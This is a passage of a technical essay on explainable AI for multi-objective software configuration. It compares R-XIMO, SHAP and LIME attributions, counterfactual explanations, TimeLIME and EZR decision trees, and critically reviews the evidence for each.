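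R-XIMO helps someone who is choosing a compromise between goals step by step. At each step, the user states a desired value for every goal, and the optimiser returns a Pareto optimal solution close to those values. The user may not understand why the desired values led to that solution, so R-XIMO treats them as features and the resulting goal values as outputs, then runs KernelSHAP. With $k$ goals, this gives a $k \times k$ table showing how each desired value affected each resulting value.

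Suppose the toy program's engineer asks for a runtime of 60 and an energy use of 60. The optimiser measures how far each Pareto optimal configuration misses each target and divides the miss by that goal's range across these configurations. It then picks the configuration whose largest miss is smallest. A with B misses the energy target by 10 out of a range of 30, or 0.33. B alone misses the runtime target by 30 out of a range of 50, or 0.6. The optimiser therefore picks A with B, which has a runtime of 40 and an energy use of 70.

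For comparison, wishes of 90 and 40 would have produced B alone. With those as the reference, the SHAP values are:

| | Effect of the runtime wish | Effect of the energy wish |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting runtime | −25 | −25 |
| Resulting energy | +15 | +15 |

If the engineer now wants lower energy use, R-XIMO searches the energy row for the rival, which is the other goal whose wish did the most harm. Here the rival can only be runtime, so the advice is to ask for less energy and accept a longer runtime. Lowering the energy wish to 55 without changing the runtime wish would still give A with B. If the engineer also relaxes the runtime wish to 70, the optimiser switches to B alone, and energy use falls from 70 to 40.

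The table is still a set of separate SHAP explanations, one per row, so it is consistent with Biccari and colleagues' theorem. R-XIMO captures trade-offs by changing what counts as a feature. It shows how the wishes conflict, but not which of the program's settings cause the conflict.

Misitano and colleagues tested the advice on two design problems, one about river pollution with five goals and one about car safety with three. They started from random wishes, changed them in five different ways, and checked how often the chosen goal improved. The figures below are averages over three optimisers and four sizes of change:

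| Change to the wishes | River | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more on the chosen goal and less on its rival (R-XIMO's advice) | 79% | 75% |
| Ask for more on the chosen goal only | 73% | 73% |
| Ask for more on the chosen goal and less on some other goal | 70% | 72% |
| Ask for less on the rival only | 71% | 64% |
| Ask for less on some other goal only | 52% | 55% |

The last two rows are good evidence that SHAP identifies real rivals, since relaxing the rival worked more often than relaxing a different goal. The practical gain over just asking for more was smaller, at 6 percentage points for the river problem and about 3 for the car problem. But success rates don't measure the size of the improvement. For the river problem, with one of the optimisers and the largest change in wishes, the median improvement was 13.8% with R-XIMO's advice and 4.8% without it.

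An alternative is to turn the trade-off into a classification problem. *Explainable AI in Multi-Objective Design Optimization*, a bachelor's thesis by de Zeeuw (2022), sorted designs for a welded beam into four classes: best on one goal, best on the other, a good compromise, or poor. A random forest was trained to predict the class, and LIME, SHAP and two other methods were used to explain its predictions. This connects trade-offs to the design variables, but someone has to draw the boundaries between the classes, and the methods differed on which variables mattered most.

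Misitano and colleagues also had an expert in Finnish forest management use R-XIMO to balance timber income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat. The expert found the suggestions easy to follow and thought they had reduced the number of attempts needed. This is one person's impression, and the expert did not do a session without R-XIMO for comparison. Each suggestion came with a written explanation, but the expert read none of them during the session because "they were too long."

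## Why an attribution is not advice on what to change

In the toy program, switching A off while B stays on makes the program worse, raising its distance to ideal from 0.750 to 0.833, where lower is better. Yet SHAP gives A an attribution of +0.044 for this distance, which an engineer could easily take as a reason to switch A off.

The attribution is correct, but it averages a rise of 0.171 with B off and a fall of 0.083 with B on. The engineer's program has B on, so only the fall matters for the decision.

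The mismatch can be larger with more features. Shapley's formula gives the effect of removing a feature from the complete instance a weight of only 1/M, where M is the number of features. For the software-tuning task with 88 features, this weight is just over 1%. The remaining weight is on the feature's effect in smaller coalitions. This doesn't matter if the features don't interact. For energy, A's attribution of +30 equals what the engineer would save by switching A off.

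LIME can mislead in the same way. At the package's default width for three columns, its slope for A is about +0.025. The slope has the correct sign for advice on changing A, which is negative, only at widths below about 0.83.

An attribution shows what contributed to a prediction, compared with some reference. It doesn't necessarily show what would change the prediction or the real outcome, and a change that alters the prediction may not alter the outcome. For example, one model in the first section attributed A's savings to C. Switching C off raises that model's prediction from 40 to 90, but the real runtime would stay at 40.

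Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, using the example of a rejected loan applicant. They separate the question "why did the system deny me credit", which is about the bank's software, from "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about the applicant. They add that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

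### Following an attribution as a recipe

An attribution can also have the right sign but the wrong size. Suppose the engineer wants to switch B off to free memory and can accept a runtime of up to 70. With everything off as the reference, B's runtime attribution is −25, so the engineer might expect the runtime to rise from 40 to 65, but it would actually rise to 80.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built a toolkit called LEAF that measures this kind of error for classifiers. One of its measures, *prescriptivity*, treats an explanation as a recipe for changing a prediction and tests the recipe on the model:

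1. Write the explanation as a weighted sum $g$ of the features. LIME's surrogate already has this form. For SHAP, divide each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its background value.
2. Find the nearest point $x'$ at which $g$ equals 0.5, the boundary between the two classes.
3. Query the real model $f$ at $x'$ and calculate the score:

$$\text{prescriptivity} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|f(x') - 0.5|}{0.5}\right)$$

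A prescriptivity score of 1 means that the model's output at $x'$ is exactly on the boundary, as the explanation predicted. In one example, a neural network gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Making the changes derived from the SHAP explanation lowered the risk score to about 0.49. These changes involved three features, including systolic blood pressure, which dropped from 235 to 125.5. Amparore and colleagues chose this example because its prescriptivity was high.

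Another experiment compared six types of model on a data set about drug use. The recipes worked well for linear and logistic models, though LIME needed more features than SHAP. SHAP's recipes worked moderately well for random forests. Both methods did poorly for nearest-neighbour models, neural networks and support vector machines. People would have more reason to use these three models, because they were right on 83% to 93% of the test cases, compared with only 58% to 59% for the linear and logistic models.

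Prescriptivity measures how close a recipe brings the score to the boundary. A recipe that lowers the smoker's score to 0.51 gets 0.98 without changing the class, while one that lowers it to 0.10 changes the class but gets only 0.20. Amparore and colleagues also warn that $x'$ may be unlike any real case, and that changing the prediction wouldn't necessarily improve the patient's health.

### Searching for a change that works

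A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to an instance, usually the smallest one available, that would make the model give a different output. Anyone can check it by querying the model on the changed instance.

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, give the example of a model that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. A counterfactual for a user called Sam is a list of films without which the model would no longer predict "male". Trying every combination of films takes too long. For one user with 34 films, this search took nearly two hours to find that removing six of them changed the prediction.

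Ramon and colleagues therefore used attributions to guide the search. Their methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, rank the films with LIME or SHAP, remove the top one and query the model. If the class hasn't changed, they remove the top two, then the top three, and so on up to 30. Any list they return changes the prediction, but a poor ranking may make the list longer than necessary or prevent them from finding one.

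They tested both methods on 13 data sets against SEDC, an older search that doesn't use attributions. With non-linear models, the results included the following:

| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions explained, average of all 13 data sets | 88% | 92% | 89% | – |
| Median features removed, newsgroup messages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Median features removed, Facebook likes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
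| Median features removed, Libimseti (a dating site) | 2 | 4.2 | 5 | 19 |

This is good evidence that LIME and SHAP can find features that matter to a decision, since removing features at random required far longer lists. But on Libimseti, their lists were at least twice as long as SEDC's. SHAP-C also explained only 75% of a non-linear model's predictions on highly unbalanced fraud data. For the other 25%, SHAP had given every feature an attribution of zero. Generating 7,000 instances instead of 5,000 raised the share explained to as much as 100%.

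Removing a feature makes sense for this kind of data, where zero means that the film or word is absent, but less sense for an applicant's age or blood pressure. Even Sam can't act on the counterfactual, because he has already watched the films.

### Limiting advice to changes that people make

Peng and Menzies (2021), in *How to Improve AI Tools (by Adding in SE Knowledge)*, tried to use LIME to advise programmers on how to reduce defects, but it kept recommending changes with no precedent in the project's history. Their variant, TimeLIME, recommends changing a feature only if it is among the five that changed most between the last two releases.

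Peng and Menzies used data from eight open-source Java projects, with three consecutive releases each. The data included twenty measurements of each piece of code, such as its number of lines and how many other classes use it. They trained a random forest on the first release and used LIME to explain its predictions for buggy files in the second. If LIME's weights linked a feature's current range to defects, the plan recommended moving the feature to the mirror-image range, such as from low to high. Plain LIME's plans included all such features, while TimeLIME's kept only those among the top five.

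The third release showed what the developers had changed. For each file, Peng and Menzies calculated how closely the plan matched the new code, then used that overlap to weight the number of bugs fixed or added. TimeLIME scored best on seven of the eight projects, all except Camel. Plain LIME's plans matched about half of the features or fewer, which was not significantly better than random plans.

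Peng and Menzies say their test shows a historical association and doesn't prove that following a plan would reduce defects. The developers never saw the plans. Splitting a file in two can also reduce its line count without removing any bugs.

The TimeLIME study's scoring also favours short plans. A feature that the plan leaves alone counts as a match if it stays within its current range. If developers left 16 of the 20 features in their old ranges, a plan to change nothing would match 80% of the features. The study compared TimeLIME only with plain LIME and random plans, so it doesn't show how much of TimeLIME's lead came from better advice and how much from recommending fewer changes. Plain LIME may also have been hurt by the planner's rule of moving a feature to the mirror-image range, which isn't part of LIME.

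### When the counterfactual is unrealistic

Counterfactual searches need some limit of this kind too. In the earlier cache example, C was allowed only with A, and a decision tree that split on C first was right about every allowed configuration. Suppose the program runs with only B on, which takes 90, and the engineer wants a runtime below 50. Switching A on gives 40. The tree also predicts 40 for switching C on, but the program can't run with C on and A off. Both options change a single setting, so a search for the smallest change could return the one that doesn't work.

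One solution is to give the search several aims. Ramon and colleagues rank two, first removing as few features as possible and then preferring the set that lowers the model's score most. In *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) keep four aims separate: the output should be close to the desired one, the changes should be small, few features should change, and the result should resemble the training data. The search returns a set of Pareto optimal counterfactuals for the user to choose from. In the cache example, A and C tie on the first three aims, but only A with B appears in the logs, so the fourth aim rules out C.

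Those four aims concern the explanation, not the program's own goals. But counterfactuals also suit models with several outputs, because each one is a complete configuration. A counterfactual with A off, for example, shows the engineer both the energy saved and the runtime added. (The small trees in the next section support similar what-if comparisons.)

A counterfactual can resemble the training data and still be unachievable. A rejected applicant made ten years younger would look like many real applicants, but nobody can become younger, so someone also has to specify which features people can change. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, add that a diverse set of counterfactuals can suggest contradictory actions, and that methods that search by minimising a loss function don't guarantee that the result meets all their objectives.

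When a decision has many counterfactuals, a company can also choose which to reveal. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. It doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Both statements are true of the model, and an honest bank would have to disclose the one about gender.

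A counterfactual describes the model, even when the change it proposes is realistic. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a study in which ten clinicians rated explanations of a heart-disease model. One counterfactual stated that reducing a patient's cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would lower the risk by 15%. The clinicians gave counterfactuals an average of 4.2 out of 5, and one comment praised them as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". But the 15% is how much the model's output changes when someone lowers the cholesterol value in its input. A doctor who wants to know what treatment would achieve needs evidence from patients who had it, whereas software engineers can often test a change by running the changed program.

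### Decisions made with explanations

Many studies measure whether people like or trust an explanation, which doesn't show whether it helps them decide. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, for example, 11 of 12 cardiologists surveyed thought SHAP-based reports increased trust in a model's predictions. The survey didn't compare their diagnoses with and without the reports. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found none that had tested whether explanations influenced clinical decisions.

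Recent experiments that do measure decisions have mostly found little benefit. In the study of case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the odds of a correct decision with each of the eight Shapley versions were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the version with the best accuracy runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional SHAP.

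Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. Some participants had no AI, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four types of explanation, including Shapley attributions and counterfactuals. Accuracy was somewhat higher with attributions (p = 0.035) and with counterfactuals (p = 0.015), but neither result met the study's 1% significance threshold.

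A follow-up analysis found a clearer gain from counterfactuals, which Cau and Spano describe as an improvement in overall accuracy. Their figures suggest that counterfactuals helped people when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. The effect of counterfactuals was +0.87 in log-odds, and its interaction with a correct AI prediction was −0.84, so if the model was coded in the usual way, the two almost cancel out when the AI is right. Such help would be useful, but a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions, so a survey about clarity would have favoured attributions.

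Explanations have helped more on some other tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help, and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. It also reanalysed an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts, and found that the value of explanations differed substantially between the two tasks. The paper recommends first testing how well people do without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they miss.

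The older results are also mixed. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) summarises two experiments from 2021. In one, by Jesus and colleagues, people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations made less accurate decisions than people who saw only the raw data. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect AI recommendations and didn't improve the joint performance of people and AI.

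Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, came closer to asking what would change a prediction. They showed LIME or SHAP explanations to 46 people with technical backgrounds, then asked them how a house-price model would treat new cases. People predicted the model's decisions about equally well with either method. Adding counterfactuals and misclassified examples improved their predictions, and with these additions LIME's users did better than SHAP's. SHAP's explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near the boundary between two classes. Advice on what to change would be most useful in those cases, because a small change is most likely to alter the decision there.

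## Small decision trees as an alternative for several goals

An engineer who wants a better configuration may not need an explanation of an existing model. EZR, a tool from Rayegan and Menzies, searches a table of possible configurations for a good one and explains the choice with a small decision tree. Like VEER, it fits one tree to a single score that covers every goal.

LIME and SHAP need a trained model to query. EZR starts with a table that lists each configuration's features but not its goal values, and it measures those values for a small share of the rows. Rayegan and Menzies call each such measurement a *label*. A label can take a lot of work to obtain, because measuring one configuration may mean building a system and running its tests. LIME's 5,000 queries take little work by comparison, but LIME can run them only after someone has collected the labels to train the model.

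### Choosing which configurations to measure

EZR scores each labelled configuration by its distance to ideal, then decides what to label next:

1. Label four configurations at random and sort them by distance.
2. Put the best √N of the N labelled configurations in a "best" group and the others in a "rest" group.
3. For each unlabelled configuration, estimate how likely its feature values are in each group. Label the one with the highest ratio of best to rest.
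4. Sort again and repeat until the budget runs out, normally at 50 labels.

The estimates in step 3 come from *naive Bayes*, which calculates a separate probability for each feature value and multiplies the probabilities together.

Suppose EZR has labelled four configurations of the toy program: everything off, A alone, B alone, and A with C. B alone and everything off have the shortest distances, so they form the best group. Adding one to every count, so that no probability is zero, gives these ratios for the other four configurations:

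| Settings on | Likelihood in "best" | Likelihood in "rest" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0.094 | 0.094 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.094 | 0.094 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.3 |

EZR would label B with C next, which has a distance of 0.833. The program with all three settings on has the lowest ratio, although it ties for the shortest distance (0.750). Both labelled configurations with A on have B off, and naive Bayes scores each feature separately, so it can't represent a setting that helps only alongside another. In this example, once B with C joins the best group, the program with all three settings on has the highest ratio, and EZR labels it next.

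The budget of 50 comes from a formula for random draws. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the configurations is good enough, the number of draws needed to find one with confidence $C$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - \varepsilon)}$$

Rayegan and Menzies treat differences below 0.35 standard deviations as negligible and assume that the scores span six standard deviations. That makes $\varepsilon$ 0.35/6, and a confidence of 95% requires 50 draws. The calculation assumes evenly spread scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 0.4% of configurations would be that close to the best, and 50 random draws would find one about 18% of the time. Their experiments support a budget of 50 better than the calculation does. On data sets with fewer than 20 features, smaller budgets often did significantly worse, and larger ones rarely did better.

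The formula describes random draws, so it doesn't show how much naive Bayes adds. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) compares random draws with naive Bayes on 127 optimisation tasks. It calls the naive Bayes version LITE and a distance-based variant EZR. A score of 0 means no better than the average configuration in the data, and 100 means the best one.

| Labels | Naive Bayes | Random choice |
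|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 54 |
| 24 | 77 | 73 |
| 50 | 83 | 78 |
| 200 | 90 | 87 |

Naive Bayes helps, but most of the improvement comes from measuring a few dozen configurations and keeping the best.

Unlike LIME and SHAP, EZR measures only configurations that are rows of the table, so it never queries an impossible one if the table lists only valid ones. This is valuable for systems with many constraints, like the Scrum model. But EZR deliberately concentrates on promising configurations, so its tree has less evidence about why a poor configuration is poor. Rayegan and Menzies warn that EZR may overlook rare but critical cases.

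### Growing the tree

EZR then grows a regression tree from the labelled rows. At each step it chooses the split that leaves the least variation in distance within the two branches. For a split into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ rows, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it minimises

$$\frac{n_1 s_1 + n_2 s_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Across the toy program's eight configurations, the standard deviation of the distance is 0.18. Splitting on B reduces it to 0.06, splitting on A reduces it to 0.16, and splitting on C doesn't reduce it. The tree therefore splits on B first and on A second, like the one fitted to VEER's ranks. Its four leaves show that A helps only alongside B, which SHAP's single value of +0.044 for A doesn't show.

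To make a recommendation, EZR passes the remaining configurations through the tree, labels the ten with the best predictions, and returns the best of those. It usually uses 60 labels in total.

The tree is small because it has few examples to split. Rayegan and Menzies suggest that 32 examples, with at least two per leaf, give a tree of no more than 16 lines and 8 variables. Their example with 32 labels is larger, with nearly 30 lines, and the full version uses nine features. Menzies and colleagues report that trees grown from fewer than 100 labels use fewer than ten variables, even when thousands are available. Trees get larger with more labels. On a Scrum data set where EZR used 8,010 labels, just the path to the best leaf involved 15 features.

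*Zoom, Don't Wander* (2026) gives an example from project planning in which the tree used 7 of 26 features. In the part of the table it selected, defects were 1,258, compared with a baseline of 5,917, and effort was 199, compared with 656. The paper reports reductions of about 470% and 329%, but the correct figures are 79% and 70%.

### One project explained by LIME, SHAP and EZR

Rayegan and Menzies compared the explanations on the software-project data from the first section. The table has 1,001 hypothetical projects, each with 20 features and five goals. Four goals are to minimise risk, effort, and the experience required of analysts and programmers, and the fifth is to maximise the code delivered. For LIME and SHAP, they trained a LightGBM model (a large collection of decision trees) to predict distance to ideal.

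| Method | Result for the project | Features it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | predicted distance 0.50 | schedule constraint (SCED) and analyst capability (ACAP) raise it; process maturity (PMAT) lowers it |
| SHAP | predicted distance 0.443 | execution-time constraints (TIME) lower it; documentation (DOCU) raises it |
| EZR | a leaf of two examples | storage (STOR), team cohesion (TEAM), familiarity with the type of project (PREC), platform changes (PVOL), staff continuity (PCON) and ACAP |

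The LIME and SHAP displays give different predictions for the same project, as the BreakDown and SHAP charts did in the first section. The project's true distance was about 0.45. Some of the disagreement about features may come from the difference in predictions, and nobody knows the correct list of features for the project.

EZR's explanation is a path through the tree. The project's path tests six features, starting with STOR (5 or less) and TEAM (2 to 4), and ends at a leaf with two of the labelled projects. The user can look up those two projects and see how they did.

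The leaf also has a *win* score, which rescales distance so that higher is better:

$$\text{win} = 100\left(1 - \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\text{median}} - d_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the leaf's distance, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\text{median}}$ are the shortest and median distances in the data. The best configuration scores 100, one at the median distance scores 0, and anything worse than the median scores below 0. In the toy program, A with B scores 100, B alone scores 54, everything off scores −54, and A alone scores −148.

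The project's leaf has a win score of 55. The last split on its path is on ACAP, and the neighbouring leaf, for projects with ACAP above 4, scores 76. Rayegan and Menzies conclude that the manager should consider hiring or training more skilled analysts. Neither a LIME chart nor a SHAP chart shows both a threshold to cross and the resulting score, although a user could change ACAP in the LightGBM model and read the new prediction. A counterfactual search would automate that.

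The advice also shows the drawback of merging the goals. The paper defines ACAP as the skill and experience of the analysts, but one of the five goals is to require as little analyst experience as possible. The rise from 55 to 76 doesn't show whether the result for that goal got worse. A user would have to inspect the individual projects in each leaf to find out.

A readable tree can also be misread. The paper defines TEAM as how well the team works together, but its commentary takes a TEAM value of 4 or less to mean a smaller and more cohesive team. If higher values mean more cohesion, as the definition suggests, a manager who followed the path literally would avoid the most cohesive teams. The condition seems more likely to reflect a quirk of the 32 examples than good management.

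Rayegan and Menzies call EZR's explanations clearer and more actionable than those of LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. They base this on their own answers to ten questions that users commonly ask about AI systems, and go through the questions in detail only for EZR. No practitioners compared the displays.

### Results on 60 data sets

The evidence that EZR finds good configurations is stronger. Rayegan and Menzies compared it with five regression models, including LightGBM and a neural network, each trained on all the training labels. They repeated each test 20 times and calculated EZR's win score as a percentage of the best model's.

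| Features in the data | Data sets | EZR reached at least 90% | Labels EZR used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 22 | 18 | 60 |
| 7 to 19 | 19 | 11 | 60 |
| 20 or more | 19 | 17 | 60 to 8,010 |
| All | 60 | 46 | – |

EZR reached at least 70% on 55 of the 60. It usually had 810 labels in the group with the most features, which makes its high success rate there less surprising. Its worst results came from the middle group. On the software system SS-W, it scored 53 and the best model scored 99. On the software-project data, which is the illustrated case, it scored 60 and plain linear regression scored 75, so that case isn't one of the 46.

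They also gave EZR and two established optimisers, SMAC and DEHB, the same number of labels. With 50 labels each, EZR was in the top statistical group on nearly all the data sets, far more often than either optimiser. With 200, the differences were smaller.

These scores measure how well EZR finds good configurations rather than how well its tree explains them. EZR returns the best of ten configurations that it has just measured, so it can score well even if the tree makes many errors. The best of ten configurations picked at random would, on average, rank in about the top 9%. A high score doesn't show that the tree's splits identify the features that matter.

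A feature-selection experiment comes closer to testing that. Rayegan and Menzies had EZR, SHAP and two other methods rank the features, kept the same number of top features from each ranking, and trained a new model on them. If a ranking identifies useful features, the new model should still find good configurations. EZR used at most 150 labels to produce its ranking, and SHAP used all the labels in the training data. These are some of the win scores, with LightGBM as the new model:

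| Data set | Features kept | EZR | SHAP | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 9 of 20 | 53 | 62 | 58 |
| Scrum, 10,000 rows | 8 of 124 | 92 | 88 | 97 |
| Feature model FFM-1000 | 7 of 1,044 | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| Software system SS-V | 4 of 16 | 63 | 95 | 96 |

When the target was 75% of the best result, the methods did about equally well. At 90%, only SHAP consistently beat EZR, mainly on data with many features. Menzies and colleagues cite this line of work to support the claim that EZR's trees rank features as well as SHAP, but this holds only for the 75% target. EZR's result is still impressive given how few labels it used. The test is less informative for the 22 data sets with six or fewer features, because the selection often removed only one feature or none.

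Ganguly and Menzies propose a way to tell in advance whether a few labels will be enough. They divide the data into buckets along several dimensions and count the occupied buckets per row. In one case, 10,000 rows occupied only about 100 of 4,096 possible buckets, so most rows resembled many others. They recommend simple methods with up to 50 labels if the ratio is below 0.05, and more complex methods if it is 0.20 or higher.

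As published, the test can't give that warning. It counts a bucket as occupied only if the bucket has at least twice as many rows as there are dimensions, and it uses at least three dimensions. Each counted bucket therefore has at least six rows, so the ratio can't exceed 1/6. Thinly spread data would score close to zero, as if highly concentrated, because hardly any bucket would have enough rows to count.

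### What the tree explains

EZR's tree describes the labelled data and a combined goal, not the LightGBM model or any other model that an organisation already uses. A tree grown from past loans could give a refused applicant reasons that the bank's model doesn't use.

Fitting EZR's tree to the bank model's outputs instead of to measured outcomes would make it a surrogate, like LIME's weighted sum or LIMEtree's tree, and its fidelity would need testing. Rayegan and Menzies report no such test because EZR isn't meant to be a surrogate. It suits an engineer who is free to choose a configuration and can measure a few dozen, because that engineer may never need a black-box model. SHAP could also explain EZR's tree, but a tree with four leaves is easy to read without it.

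### Leaves with two examples

The advice about analysts is based on comparing two projects with two others. If the win scores of projects that follow the same path had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 20, almost as large as the observed gap of 21.

EZR also uses the scores to pick the split, so a large gap is likely even among irrelevant features. Four projects can form two pairs in three ways, so a feature with no effect that divides them two and two at random has a one-in-three chance of separating the two best from the two worst. With 20 such features, at least one will almost certainly do so, though some features might not divide these four projects evenly. The ACAP split may be real, since LIME also linked low analyst capability with a worse score, but four projects aren't enough to show it.

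### Different trees from the same data

If chance plays a large part in the splits, repeating the analysis should produce different trees. In *Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?*, Rayegan and Menzies (2026) ran EZR four times on the software-project data, changing only the random seed, and got four trees with markedly different structures and features. A manager who reran the analysis could have received different advice.

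That paper is a registered report, a study plan published before the results. In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026) later measured the problem on 127 tasks. For each task, they grew 20 trees and had each predict the scores of the same 100 unseen rows. They counted the trees as agreeing on a row if the standard deviation of the 20 predictions was less than 35% of the standard deviation in the data.

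| | Default settings | Refined settings |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used to grow the tree | 20 | 50 |
| What EZR labels next | the row with the highest naive Bayes ratio | the row closest to the centre of the best group |
| Smallest leaf | 2 | 3 |
| Rows on which the 20 trees agreed | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| The same, with a limit of 100% instead of 35% | 31.7% | 65.8% |
| Tasks with top-ranked recommendations | 74 | 119 |

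The refined settings, which also include a different way of scoring splits, improved both the agreement and the recommendations but barely made the trees' structures more alike.

Rayegan and colleagues attribute this to the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models fit the same data almost equally well. They accept varied structures as long as the recommendations are consistent, and they advise against over-interpreting the features in any single tree, because other runs select different features but make the same recommendations. Agreement on 13.7% of rows is weak support for the claim that the recommendations stay the same. The advice also weakens the case for EZR as an explanation method, since the path to a leaf is a list of features from a single tree.

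Comparing these figures with the variation between two SHAP runs on a fixed model would be unfair, because EZR grows a new model each time. A closer comparison is to retrain the model before each SHAP run, which can also reorder SHAP's features, as described earlier. But users of LIME and SHAP often have one fixed model to explain, while an EZR user has no reason to prefer the tree from one seed to the tree from another.

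### Splits and causes

In 2025, Rayegan and Menzies made the bold claim that EZR belongs on all three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, while LIME and SHAP belong only on the lowest. From lowest to highest, the rungs cover questions about associations, interventions, and what would have happened otherwise. Their reason was that an EZR user can change a feature, follow the new path and read off a new score.

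Following a new path shows what the tree predicts for different inputs. It shows the effect of an intervention only if the tree's splits are causal, but EZR chooses splits by how well they separate good scores from bad ones. A tree grown from the logs where A and C are always on together could split on C as easily as on A. If it split on C, it would give the same bad advice as the model in the first section. In the 2026 plan, Rayegan and Menzies describe EZR's splits as "fundamentally correlational".

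The plan is to filter out misleading features before growing the tree, removing any feature whose association with the score disappears once another feature is known. This works when the data include a third factor that drives both the feature and the score. It can't help with the logs, because A and C carry identical information.

The filter can also remove a real cause. Suppose A turns on a cache, C records whether the cache is running, and only the cache saves time. Once C is known, A doesn't help predict the runtime, so the filter would discard A, the one setting the engineer can change. Rayegan and Menzies acknowledge that their filter can't establish the direction of cause and effect.

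The plan is to test whether such filtering makes trees more stable, which is a separate question from whether the remaining splits are causal. Rayegan and colleagues have since tested stability by adding a similar filter and another change to the split scoring. Agreement rose from 13.7% to 18.8% of rows, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the quality of the recommendations was about the same. The plan also includes a survey in which experts judge which features affect which goals, so that agreement among the trees can be compared with agreement among the experts.

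An engineer tuning software can often check a split directly by measuring a configuration, changing only the setting used in the split, and measuring again. EZR's final ten labels don't provide this check, because they go to the configurations with the best predictions, which may differ in many features. A project manager can't check a split this way, because nobody can rerun the same project with better analysts.
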